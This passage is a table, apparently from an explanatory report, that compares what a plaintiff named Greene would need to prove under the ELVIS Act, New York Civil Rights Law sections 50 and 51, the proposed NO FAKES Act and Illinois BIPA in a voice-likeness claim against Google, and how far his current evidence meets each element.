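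### What Greene would have to prove

| Law | What a plaintiff must prove | Does Greene's present evidence address it? |
|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee (in force) | People can readily identify the voice as his, and Google knew he had not authorized its use | Identification: partly, through listeners who named him. Knowledge: very little |
| Civil Rights Law sections 50 and 51, New York (in force) | Google used his voice for advertising or trade in New York without written consent | Commercial use: yes. Whether the voice is legally his: only partly |
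| NO FAKES Act (federal bill) | The voice is a highly realistic replica of him, Google knew or avoided knowing this, and the safe harbor does not apply | Resemblance: partly. Knowledge: very little |
| BIPA, Illinois (in force) | Google took data that could identify him from his recordings without a written release, with enough of a connection to Illinois | No. The resemblance is only weak evidence that Google had his recordings |
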